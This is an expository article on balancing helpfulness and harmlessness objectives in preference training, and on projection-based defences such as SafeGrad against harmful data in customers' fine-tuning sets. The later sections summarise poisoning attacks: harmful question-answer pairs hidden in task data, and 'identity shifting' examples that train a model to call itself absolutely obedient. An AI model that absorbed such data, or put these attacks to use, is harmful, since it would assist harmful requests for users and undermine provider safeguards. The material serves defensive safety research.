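Preference data can carry more than one label per pair of answers. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 83,000 pairs, annotators marked separately which answer was more helpful and which was more harmless. For a dangerous question, they may mark a detailed answer as more helpful and a refusal as more harmless. Merging the labels into one preference gives a single gradient, while training on each label separately gives one gradient per objective, which the algorithm must combine at every step.

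In reinforcement learning, the developer trains a separate reward model on each label and computes a loss from each model's scores. In DPO, each label gives its own loss,

$$L_i(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^- \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers under objective $i$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

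One source of conflict, easy to see in DPO, is disagreement between helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Suppose each response pair has one label for each objective. Before the first update, a pair contributes identical gradients to the two losses if its labels agree and exactly opposite gradients if they disagree. Write $A$ for the total contribution of the agreeing pairs and $B$ for that of the disagreeing pairs. The two gradients are $A + B$ and $A - B$. Their inner product is $\|A\|^2 - \|B\|^2$, so they conflict from the start if $B$ is longer than $A$.

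### The shortest vector between two gradients

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced in 2012, combines gradients by finding the shortest vector in their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. For two gradients, the convex hull is the line segment between their tips. Helpfulness plays the part of the task here, so let $g_T$ be the helpfulness gradient and $g_S$ the harmlessness gradient. MGDA chooses the weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that minimises the length of $\alpha g_T + (1-\alpha) g_S$. The solution is

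$$\alpha = \frac{\|g_S\|^2 - g_T \cdot g_S}{\|g_T - g_S\|^2},$$

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside the range.

In the earlier example, the task gradient is (3, 1) and the safety gradient is (−1, 2). The task gradient gets a weight of (5 + 1)/17, or 6/17, and the safety gradient gets 11/17. The combined vector is (7/17, 28/17), or about (0.41, 1.65), and a step against it lowers each loss by 49/17, or about 2.9, times the learning rate. A step against the plain average of the gradients would lower the task loss by 4.5 times the learning rate and the safety loss by 2 times the learning rate.

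The rates are equal because the shortest vector from the origin to a line is perpendicular to that line. The MGDA vector therefore has a zero inner product with $g_T - g_S$, and so has the same inner product with both gradients. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, prove the same for any number of objectives, provided that each weight lies strictly between 0 and 1. This condition always holds for two conflicting gradients. If two gradients point in similar directions and one is much shorter, the shortest vector can be the short gradient, and MGDA then gives the long one zero weight.

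A small enough step against the shortest vector lowers every loss, unless that vector is zero, in which case the model is at a Pareto-critical point and MGDA stops. Each MGDA step is equivalent to a step on a weighted sum of the losses. In the example, the safety weight is 11/6, or about 1.8, well inside the range from 0.2 to 10 that lowers both losses. Unlike fixed weighting, MGDA recalculates the weight as the gradients change.

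### Why short gradients get large weights

When two gradients are perpendicular, the formula reduces to $\alpha = \|g_S\|^2 / (\|g_T\|^2 + \|g_S\|^2)$. Each weight is then inversely proportional to the squared length of its gradient, so a gradient ten times as long as the other gets a hundredth of the weight. In the example, this approximation gives 1/3 and 2/3, close to the exact 6/17 and 11/17. Researchers have measured many cosines between whole-model gradients that are closer to zero than the example's −0.14. If the gradients in preference training are also nearly perpendicular, MGDA mostly reweights objectives by gradient length, and the angle between the gradients has little effect on the weights.

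MGDA gives more weight to objectives with smaller gradients. This is a problem because an objective's gradient is often small when there is little left to improve. If the harmlessness gradient is zero, MGDA gives it all the weight, and training stops even if the model is still unhelpful.

Li and colleagues' method, GAPO, divides each gradient by the $p$-th power of its length, with $p$ set to 1 or 2, before solving the same problem. They prove that the losses then fall in proportion to $\|g_i\|^p$, so objectives with longer gradients improve faster. They intend this because they treat a long gradient as a sign that an objective still needs work.

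With two objectives, GAPO turns out to be simpler than it looks. When $p = 1$, both rescaled gradients have length 1, so by symmetry each gets a weight of one half whatever the angle between them. The method just adds two unit vectors. When $p = 2$, the weights on the original gradients are proportional to

$$1 - \frac{g_T \cdot g_S}{\|g_T\|^2} \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \frac{g_T \cdot g_S}{\|g_S\|^2}.$$

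Both equal 1 when the gradients are perpendicular, so GAPO then follows the plain sum, which it was meant to improve on. The table shows the safety weight each method implies and how much the task loss falls per unit decrease in the safety loss, for the original example and for a task gradient ten times as long.

| Method | Safety weight, task gradient (3, 1) | Task fall per unit of safety fall | Safety weight, task gradient (30, 10) | Task fall per unit of safety fall |
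|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 2.25 | 1 | safety loss rises |
| MGDA | 1.8 | 1 | 67 | 1 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 14 | 14 |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 1.1 | 2 | 3.0 | 200 |

All three methods prevent the rise in safety loss that the plain sum causes with the longer gradient. They differ greatly in how much they improve safety, and the geometry does not determine which amount is right.

A short gradient can mean that an objective is close to its minimum, or that it is far away on a gentle slope. *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) therefore divides each gradient by its objective's current loss before calculating the weights. If the lowest possible loss is zero, the loss divided by the gradient's length is a rough estimate of the distance to the minimum. Objectives that seem further from their minimum get larger weights.

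MGDA-Decoupled then applies these weights to the original gradients rather than the divided ones, so it no longer guarantees that both losses fall. Suppose the task loss is 1 and the safety loss is 4 in the original example. The divided gradients are (3, 1) and (−0.25, 0.5), and the resulting weights are 0.05 and 0.95. Applied to the original gradients, these amount to a safety weight of 18, which is above the limit of 10, and the task loss rises by 0.43 times the learning rate. The method therefore doesn't always find a shared descent direction, although Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe it as doing so.

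### GAPO with reward and cost models

Li and colleagues took a version of Mistral-7B that had already had supervised fine-tuning and trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. They scored its answers for helpfulness with a reward model and for harmfulness with a cost model, both from an earlier project called Safe RLHF, and reversed the sign of the cost score. They then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to turn each score into a loss, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The table gives average scores on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts.

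| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.3 | 1.8 | 69% |
| PPO on helpfulness only | 9.5 | −11.8 | 39% |
| PPO on harmlessness only | −7.2 | 13.1 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.0 | 1.8 | 68% |
| Fast RL | 6.9 | 6.1 | 80% |
| MGDA | 7.3 | 5.9 | 80% |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.5 | 7.9 | 84% |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.7 | 6.8 | 82% |

Training on harmlessness alone produced a model that refused most prompts. Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on the cost score. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already nearly met that limit, so the method soon stopped optimising for harmlessness.

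MGDA raised the two scores by 5.0 and 4.2 points, which fits the theory that it improves both objectives at about the same rate. But it did no better overall than Fast RL, which adjusts the weights on the two rewards during training without comparing their gradients. On prompts from a second dataset, HH-RLHF, Fast RL beat MGDA on both scores. GAPO with $p = 1$ beat both methods on both datasets.

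Li and colleagues calculated these scores with the same reward and cost models they had used for training, so the scores mainly measure how well each method optimised its target. They also asked GPT-4o to compare the trained models with the starting model, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 adversarial prompts for harmlessness. GAPO with $p = 1$ again did better than Safe RLHF, and clearly better than GAPO with $p = 2$.

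Rescaling may not have caused these gains. The main text applies GAPO's weights to the rescaled gradients, but an appendix gives an update rule that applies them to the original losses. With two objectives and $p = 1$, both weights are always one half, so the appendix's rule uses an equally weighted sum of the losses. If the experiments followed that rule, the improvement over MGDA came from using equal fixed weights. Li and colleagues also calculated the weights from only the model's last layer to save memory, which would miss any conflict in other layers.

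#### Adding the developer's preferences

MGDA and GAPO don't let the developer favor harmlessness or helpfulness. P-GAPO, a variant that Li and colleagues designed for this purpose, scales each gradient to length 1 and adds them with weights $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_S$ that the developer chooses. It is equivalent to GAPO with $p = 1$ when the weights are equal, but unequal weights can lower one loss while raising the other. For instance, the task loss changes in proportion to $-(\lambda_T + \lambda_S \cos\varphi)$, so if $\lambda_T$ is 0.2 and $\lambda_S$ is 0.8, the task loss rises once the cosine drops below −0.25.

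Li and colleagues compared P-GAPO with PPO trained on a fixed weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards. P-GAPO did better in most cases when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, and the fixed sum did slightly better when that weight was 0.2 or 0.8. Both easily beat a third approach, which averages the parameters of a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained only for harmlessness.

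### RACO and the developer's chosen weights

Reward models add cost and can distort the preferences they learn from. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, avoid them by computing a DPO loss for each label. Their method, RACO, starts from the weighted gradient $g_0 = w_T g_T + w_S g_S$, where the developer chooses weights that add up to 1. It then adds a correction from conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method from multi-task learning. Among all vectors within a distance $c\|g_0\|$ of $g_0$, CAGrad picks the one that most improves whichever objective would improve least. The constant $c$ is below 1, and the resulting vector is

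$$G = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{G_p}{\|G_p\|}, \qquad G_p = p_T g_T + p_S g_S.$$

The correction weights $p_T$ and $p_S$ are non-negative, add up to 1 and minimise $G_p \cdot g_0 + c\|g_0\|\|G_p\|$. With two objectives, finding them requires only solving a quadratic equation.

In the running example, suppose the developer gives the task a weight of 0.8 and safety a weight of 0.2, with $c = 0.4$. The weighted gradient is (2.2, 1.2). Per unit of learning rate, it lowers the task loss by 7.8 and the safety loss by only 0.2. The correction points along the safety gradient and changes the vector to about (1.75, 2.10). The task loss now falls slightly less, by 7.4, while the safety loss falls by 2.4, about twelve times as much as before.

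Chen and colleagues worried that such corrections would override the developer's choice, so RACO clips each correction weight to the developer's weight for that objective, $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$. In this example, clipping reduces $p_S$ from 1 to 0.2 but doesn't change the step, because the correction keeps its direction and the formula scales it back to its previous length. Clipping alters a step only when the correction mixes both gradients, so it can't limit a correction that uses only the less preferred objective's gradient.

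#### What the convergence theorem guarantees

For smooth losses and small enough steps, Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is a critical point of the weighted loss $w_T L_T + w_S L_S$, where the gradient of that loss is zero. Such a point is also Pareto-critical. RACO converges to these points because its correction to the weighted gradient $g_0$ has length at most $c\|g_0\|$, which makes it too short to reverse $g_0$ and zero whenever $g_0$ is zero.

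RACO can therefore converge only to points where fixed weighting with the same weights could also converge. It may take a different path and reach a different critical point, which could matter if there are many. But the theorem does not support the idea Chen and colleagues use to motivate RACO, that weighted losses have a structural limitation that conflict handling removes.

The theorem also bounds how slowly the weighted gradient shrinks. After $T$ steps, the smallest value of its squared length is at most

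$$\frac{2\,L_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)\,T},$$

where $L_w(\theta_0)$ is the weighted loss at the start. The bound is tightest at $c = 0$, which is fixed weighting, and is 2.8 times as loose at $c = 0.8$, the highest value in their main experiments. A second theorem shows that clipping can speed up descent on the weighted loss, but the comparison is with unclipped CAGrad. Both proofs assume exact gradients, whereas the experiments used small batches, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no equivalent result for noisy gradients.

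#### Results on summaries and safety

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts, optimising for quality and conciseness. The labels for these two objectives disagreed on 60% of the 92,858 pairs. They compared RACO with AMoPO, which also uses no reward models, and with DPO using a fixed weighted loss. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved Llama's preference for better summaries, but only RACO also improved its preference for shorter ones. Across five weight settings, RACO had the best trade-off curve on both models. It also did well when faithfulness to the original post replaced conciseness.

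The safety experiments used base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, with the helpfulness and harmlessness labels from BeaverTails. RACO again gave better trade-offs according to two scoring models. But when the developer's weights strongly favoured harmlessness, its models scored slightly lower on harmlessness than the baselines and much higher on helpfulness. Many developers would welcome that exchange, but it doesn't quite match the priority they gave to harmlessness.

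GPT-5.1 also judged RACO's answers against each baseline's, with instructions to put harmlessness first. With equal weights, RACO's win rates ranged from 47% to 71%, and four of the eight were within about three points of 50%. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, they ranged from 53% to 77%. Every reported percentage is a multiple of 1/166, which suggests that each win rate comes from 166 comparisons and has a standard error of about four points. RACO's advantage over the baselines is probably real on some models, especially the Gemma base model, but many of the individual win rates are indistinguishable from a tie.

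The correction size $c$ is an extra setting to tune. Chen and colleagues chose 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma and 0.8 for the base models.

### MGDA-Decoupled on a toy problem and UltraFeedback

Vári-Kakas and colleagues first tested their method on a problem with two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

$$L_1 = \theta_1^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2, \qquad L_2 = 20\left[\exp\left((\|\theta\|^2 - 1)^2\right) - 1\right].$$

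The first loss is a shallow bowl with its minimum at (0, 1). The second is a steep valley whose floor is the unit circle, which passes through (0, 1), so that point minimises both losses. Training starts at (0.8, −0.2), where both losses are about 2.1 but the second loss's gradient is eight times as long as the first's. The cosine between the gradients there is −0.74. A strongly negative cosine at one point therefore needn't mean that the objectives are incompatible.

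MGDA-Decoupled came within 0.01 of the shared minimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for MGDA on unit-length gradients and 1,201 for a plain average. Standard MGDA never got that close because, when it reached the circle, the second gradient vanished and MGDA gave it nearly all the weight, even though the first loss was still large. The problem illustrates this weakness of MGDA well, but it tests speed, because the two losses share a minimum and require no final trade-off.

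The language model experiments used UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with four answers each. Raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues built a separate set of preference pairs for each quality. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the highest-rated answers in the dataset. The table gives the net win rate, which is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

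| Model and method | Instruction following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before training | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemma, uniform weights | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen, before training | −57.4 | −45.2 | −61.4 | −54.9 |
| Qwen, uniform weights | −53.4 | −44.5 | −57.4 | −51.7 |
| Qwen, MGDA-Decoupled | −52.0 | −43.7 | −57.1 | −51.4 |

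MGDA-Decoupled beat uniform weights in all eight comparisons, by 1.4 points in one and by less than a point in the other seven. Vári-Kakas and colleagues conclude from the consistent direction that it ended closer to the Pareto front. But they tested only whether each method improved significantly on the starting model, not whether MGDA-Decoupled improved significantly on uniform weights. On Gemma's helpfulness, uniform weights gained 1.4 points over the starting model, which wasn't significant, so MGDA-Decoupled's further 0.3 points is weak evidence of an advantage.

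Harmlessness wasn't one of the four objectives. Some of the four, such as honesty and truthfulness, overlap heavily, and all the preference pairs came from the same answers. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger gains when objectives oppose each other, as helpfulness and harmlessness can, but they didn't test this. They also point out that DPO itself may reduce conflict, because every loss pulls the model back towards the same starting point. This makes the gradients more alike, particularly when $\beta$ is large.

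### Interference without opposing gradients

MGDA and the methods derived from it are based on the assumption that objectives fail to improve together mainly because their gradients oppose each other. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested that more directly by comparing nine ways of combining objectives in reinforcement learning. They define cross-objective interference as occurring when one objective's score falls from its peak by more than the noise level and more than 15% of its range, while another objective's score improves after that peak.

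The main experiments trained models to solve maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clear steps. Of 30 runs on three small models, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that got worse. Eighteen of the 19 were on two Qwen2.5 models, while most methods improved all three objectives on a Qwen3 model of similar size. MGDA had the largest drop in accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 42 percentage points from its peak. Yet the cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly zero or above throughout training.

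On Qwen2.5-1.5B, training for accuracy alone ended at 53.5% accuracy, 6 points below its peak, while training with equal weights on all three rewards ended at 35.9%, 14 points below its peak. Most of the accuracy loss therefore came from combining the objectives. The conciseness reward may be partly responsible, because it rewards any answer shorter than the average of all answers so far in training. That average falls as answers get shorter, so the model keeps being rewarded for shortening them further. Answers shrank to about 113 tokens, compared with 505 under accuracy-only training.

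Lu and Jiang explain interference with covariance instead of gradients. Let $s$ be the combined score and $r_m$ the reward for objective $m$. An idealised update multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\eta s}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. To first order, the expected reward changes by

$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Cov}_y(r_m, s)\right],$$

where the covariance is over the model's own answers to a prompt. An objective improves if the answers with high combined scores also tend to do well on that objective. For a weighted sum of rewards, the covariance is

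$$\lambda_m \mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \neq m} \lambda_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j).$$

This has the same form as the earlier expression for a fixed weighting of gradients, with variances in place of squared lengths and covariances in place of inner products.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request half the time and refuses otherwise. Compliance scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and refusal scores the reverse. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and harmlessness 0.4, the combined score is 0.6 for compliance and 0.4 for refusal. The covariance of harmlessness with the combined score is therefore 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.05. Each update makes compliance more likely, until the model almost never refuses. Different weights can reverse this outcome, but no choice of weights improves both rewards on this prompt.

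The sign of the covariance matched a slight decline in helpfulness on an instruction-following task, where the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of prompts. But it did not reveal larger declines. Accuracy in the maths experiments fell from 50% to 36% even though its covariance was almost never negative. When Lu and Jiang trained a model to summarise news stories, its coverage score fell from 0.24 to 0.05, although the covariance for coverage was negative on only 2% of prompts. The law predicts the effect of a single small update, and these declines built up over many updates.

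#### Raising weights with COVER

COVER, the method that Lu and Jiang base on this law, adjusts the reward weights without computing a gradient for each objective. It tracks a moving average $\bar c_m$ of the covariance between each reward and the weight that the training algorithm gives each answer. If the average is below a target $c_m^*$, COVER raises the objective's weight:

$$\log \lambda_m \leftarrow \log \lambda_m + \eta_\lambda \max(0,\, c_m^* - \bar c_m).$$

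It never lowers a weight directly, although raising one reduces the others' share of the total.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, COVER improved final maths accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5% and reduced the drop from peak accuracy from 14.9 to 10.1 points, but made responses somewhat less concise. Those results used a covariance target of 0.40, far above the covariance's usual range of 0.05 to 0.16. The covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step until it made up 74% of the total. Targets within the usual range didn't reduce the drop. The benefit may therefore come mainly from a steadily rising accuracy weight, which a developer could schedule without measuring covariance.

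COVER couldn't prevent the collapse in summary coverage, and on a 7-billion-parameter model only the lowest of the four targets was reliable. Its one safety experiment is weak evidence about harmlessness because Lu and Jiang used a toxic-language classifier, which doesn't detect polite help with a dangerous request, and the model already scored 0.999 before training. The harmlessness reward barely varied, so its covariance was close to zero, and COVER raised the harmlessness weight at every step to about 70% of the total. MGDA similarly gives more weight to a finished objective when its gradient becomes very short, because neither algorithm distinguishes an objective with nothing left to gain from one that needs more training.

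#### Dynamic reward weighting

An earlier method uses gradients to set the reward weights but doesn't alter the gradients themselves. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, calculate an influence score for each objective,

$$I_i = g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k = \|g_i\|^2 + \sum_{k \neq i} g_i \cdot g_k,$$

then multiply its weight by $\exp(\eta I_i / \mu)$, where $\mu$ limits the size of the change, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. An objective gains weight if its gradient is long or if learning it also helps the others.

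This rule is nearly the opposite of MGDA. For a task gradient of (3, 1) and a safety gradient of (−1, 2), the influence scores are 9 and 4, so the rule shifts weight from safety to the task. If the task gradient is (30, 10), the scores are 990 and −5. These scores are also the rates at which a plain sum of the gradients would lower each loss, so the rule takes weight away from safety when the plain sum is already raising the safety loss. This may be an efficient way to learn objectives that support each other, but it would make the problem worse when a short safety gradient conflicts with a long task gradient.

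Lu and colleagues tested the method mainly on maths, with the same three kinds of reward. Using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, they trained Qwen3-8B to an average accuracy of 83.6% with 650 tokens per answer. Three fixed weightings reached 83.0% to 83.6% with 831 to 861 tokens. The model learned conciseness quickly, and the weight on that reward fell to about 0.2, with most of the lost weight moving to accuracy. The gains were small on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, where shorter answers were consistently less accurate.

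Lu and colleagues also offer a version with fixed weights, for developers who have already chosen them. It multiplies the whole reward by a number between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest model extends the set of best trade-offs found so far. This changes how strongly the model learns from a batch, but not the balance between objectives. In GRPO it should have almost no effect, because the algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels out any common multiplier.

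SafeSQL was the closest thing to a safety test for either version. It is a programming benchmark that rewards database queries for returning the right results and for resisting injection attacks. Both versions gave better trade-offs on it than fixed weights did. This result may not carry over to helpfulness and harmlessness, because a single query can be both correct and secure, but a model that refuses a request can't also answer it completely.

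## Projecting task updates away from the safety gradient

A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' data has less reason to seek a compromise between safety and capability, because some of the data may be intended to make the model harmful. Projection suits this situation because it removes only the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient.

### Harmful examples in customers' data

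OpenAI and other providers fine-tune models on their own servers using data that customers upload, then host the finished models. The provider doesn't choose the data but may be liable for what the model produces. Accuracy on the customer's task doesn't reveal whether fine-tuning has made the model less safe. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues added 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs to the GSM8K data on which they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy was 84.7% with the harmful pairs and 84.9% without them, but the attack success rate rose from 7.6% to 93.6%.

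A guardrail model, which is a classifier that flags unsafe text, can filter the fine-tuning data, but it misses answers that are harmful only in context, according to *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's example, the classifier flags a request for a script to attack an FBI database but passes the answer, which begins like ordinary programming help.

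Other damaging data contains little that a filter could flag. "Identity shifting" examples train a model to describe itself as absolutely obedient and to begin every answer by agreeing. In *GradShield* (2026), attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 75% of the time after fine-tuning on such examples, compared with 16% after fine-tuning on one set of openly harmful examples.

A provider can instead accept the data and restrict what the model learns from it. The provider controls the training code and can easily collect a few trusted safety examples, so it can compute a safety gradient at every step.

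### SafeGrad step by step

*SafeGrad*, by Yi and colleagues, adapts PCGrad to this setting. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the task gradient $g_T$ on a batch of the customer's data and the safety gradient $g_S$ on a batch of trusted safety examples.
2. Take their inner product. If it is zero or positive, leave the task gradient alone.
3. If it is negative, replace the task gradient with its projection onto the plane perpendicular to the safety gradient:

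$$g_T' = g_T - \frac{g_T \cdot g_S}{\|g_S\|^2}\, g_S.$$

4. Step against $g_T' + \rho g_S$, where $\rho$ is the safety weight.

In the earlier example, the task gradient is (3, 1) and the safety gradient is (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1 and the squared length of the safety gradient is 5, so the projection adds one fifth of the safety gradient to the task gradient. This gives (2.8, 1.4), which is perpendicular to (−1, 2). With $\rho = 1$, the final update is (1.8, 3.4), which equals the original task gradient plus 1.2 times the safety gradient. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to rescaling the losses at each step.

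A step against (1.8, 3.4) lowers the task loss by 8.8 times the learning rate and the safety loss by 5 times the learning rate, compared with 9 and 4 for the plain sum. This difference is small, but it matters more when the task gradient is long. With a task gradient of (30, 10), the plain sum raises the safety loss by 5 times the learning rate, while SafeGrad's update, (27, 16), still lowers it by the same amount.

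In general, whenever the gradients conflict, the two losses change to first order by

$$\Delta L_S \approx -\eta\rho\|g_S\|^2, \qquad \Delta L_T \approx -\eta\left(\|g_T\|^2\sin^2\varphi - \rho\,|g_T\cdot g_S|\right).$$

The first expression doesn't contain the task gradient, so a small enough step lowers the safety loss by the same amount as a step on safety alone, whatever the task gradient's length or source. The task loss isn't guaranteed to fall, and it rises if the safety weight is large enough (above 9.8 in the first example).

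The removed part is usually small. Its length is $|\cos\varphi|$ times that of the task gradient, so at the cosine of −0.16 that Yi and colleagues measured on wholly harmful data, about 99% of the gradient's length remains after the projection. SafeGrad removes only the first-order effect of harmful examples on the current batch of safety examples, and this protection extends to other harmful prompts only to the extent that they resemble that batch. It doesn't identify harmful examples or stop the model from learning from them.

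#### The distribution-matching loss

SafeGrad's usual safety loss is the KL divergence between the original model, with weights $\theta_0$, and the model in training:

$$L_S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

The loss averages over the safety examples only, so it doesn't directly penalise changes in how the model does the customer's task. Unlike a refusal loss, it covers every possible next token, so it also covers the many other ways of declining and of complying.

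### SafeGrad's results

In the main experiments, Yi and colleagues again trained Gemma-3-4B-IT on SST2, with harmful pairs making up 5% to 25% of the 1,000 customer examples. The provider had 100 safety examples. The experiments compared SafeGrad with ordinary fine-tuning and four other defences. SafeInstr mixes the safety examples into the customer's data, and Lisa alternates between training on the two sets. BESA teaches the model to refuse when it sees a secret trigger, which the provider then adds to every prompt. PTST leaves the safety instructions out of the prompt during training and restores them afterwards.

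| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Harmful score, 25% harmful data | Average harmful score | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.8 | 49.4 | 94.3 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 94.1 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 37.5 | 22.8 | 94.2 |
| BESA | 5.0 | 22.5 | 15.2 | 93.6 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 19.7 | 11.7 | 93.4 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 93.7 |

SafeGrad's harmful score barely changed as the share of harmful data rose, and the method reduced accuracy by about half a point. With 5% harmful data it did no better than SafeInstr, as we would expect if projection helps mainly when the task and safety gradients conflict.

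The results held on the other models and tasks. SafeGrad's average harmful score was 2.9% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 31.6% and 30.3% for SafeInstr. The other defences were less consistent. BESA, for example, scored 6.0% on Llama but 42.1% on Qwen.

On GSM8K, SafeGrad also gave higher task accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning (66.2% against 60.0%), although better safety shouldn't improve arithmetic. Fine-tuning on this data may have made Gemma worse at maths, in which case anything that kept it closer to the original model would help. Yi and colleagues don't report the original model's accuracy, so we can't check this. They don't report its harmful score either, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 4% was there from the start.

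These test conditions are favourable because the harmful training examples, the safety examples and the 1,000 test prompts all come from versions of BeaverTails. The safety gradient therefore represents the test prompts unusually well. Yi and colleagues didn't test the method on prompts from other sources or on prompts that disguise a harmful request.

#### Changing the safety weight

Yi and colleagues varied $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 and describe a clear trade-off, but the changes they measured are close to what sampling alone could produce. The harmful score fell from 4.4% to a low of 3.4%, with a standard error of about 0.6 points on 1,000 prompts. Task accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%, with a standard error of about 0.8 points on 872 test sentences. Even a 200-fold change in $\rho$ does very little here to help a provider choose a balance between safety and accuracy.

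#### Cost

SafeGrad needs a second gradient at each step and the original model's predictions. Yi and colleagues measure resource use as GPU memory multiplied by time. Ordinary fine-tuning used 7.3 gigabyte-hours, SafeGrad with a refusal loss used 14.4, and the full method used 27.7. Some of this overhead seems avoidable with LoRA, because the original model is the same network with the added matrices switched off. An implementation therefore needs another forward pass but not another copy of the weights.

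### How much of the benefit comes from projection

SafeGrad changes two things at once, the direction of the task gradient and the safety loss. The cost comparison happens to include a version that keeps the refusal loss, and its figures match those of the runs with 20% harmful data. Combining them with SafeInstr's score at that ratio gives most of a two-by-two comparison of harmful scores:

| | Refusal loss | Distribution-matching loss |
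|---|---|---|
| No projection | 32.7 (SafeInstr) | not tested |
| Projection | 11.7 | 4.4 |

In the first column, SafeGrad is 21 points below SafeInstr, but this difference combines the effects of projection and a larger safety weight. SafeGrad uses a weight of 1, about ten times SafeInstr's effective weight of about 0.1. A run with the refusal loss, $\rho = 1$ and no projection would separate the two effects, but Yi and colleagues don't report one.

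The second row is a fairer comparison, since both versions use projection and the same safety weight. The distribution-matching loss lowered the harmful score by another 7 points. It made a much larger difference when safety data was scarce. With ten safety examples and 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 31.5% with the refusal loss and 4.6% with the distribution-matching loss. Projection helps little if the safety gradient is poor. A model that sees the same ten refusals hundreds of times can memorise them, and after that their gradient probably has little to do with how the model treats other harmful prompts.

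The empty cell is the important one, because no ablation uses the distribution-matching loss without projection. That combination could do well. Suppose a single weight matters, the task pushes it with a constant gradient $g$, and the matching loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}f\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance the weight has moved and $f$ is the curvature. Under a plain weighted sum, the weight stops moving when the two gradients cancel, at a distance of

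$$|\delta| = \frac{|g|}{\rho f}.$$

So the loss alone limits the drift, and a larger safety weight tightens the limit. Projection tightens it much further, to about the length of one step, $\eta|g|$, but in one dimension it does so by blocking the task completely. A real model can learn in many more directions, and experiments are needed to determine which approach gives the better combination of safety and accuracy.

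#### No gradient at the starting weights

The distribution-matching loss has a zero gradient at the starting weights, so the projection formula divides zero by zero there. In practice, the formula is applied only when the inner product of the safety gradient and the customer's gradient is negative. At the starting weights the inner product is zero, so the first step follows the customer's gradient unaltered.

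One unprotected step out of 1,000 is harmless at ordinary learning rates. But this loss opposes only drift that has already happened. Early in training, the direction SafeGrad protects depends mostly on where the first few batches moved the weights, and the loss does not oppose a harmful example that pushes in a new direction until that example has had some effect.

The loss also can't make a model safer than the original. If the original model answers some of the harmful prompts, the loss preserves those answers, so a provider with a poorly aligned model would need a refusal loss or some other target.

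### Removing a whole safety subspace

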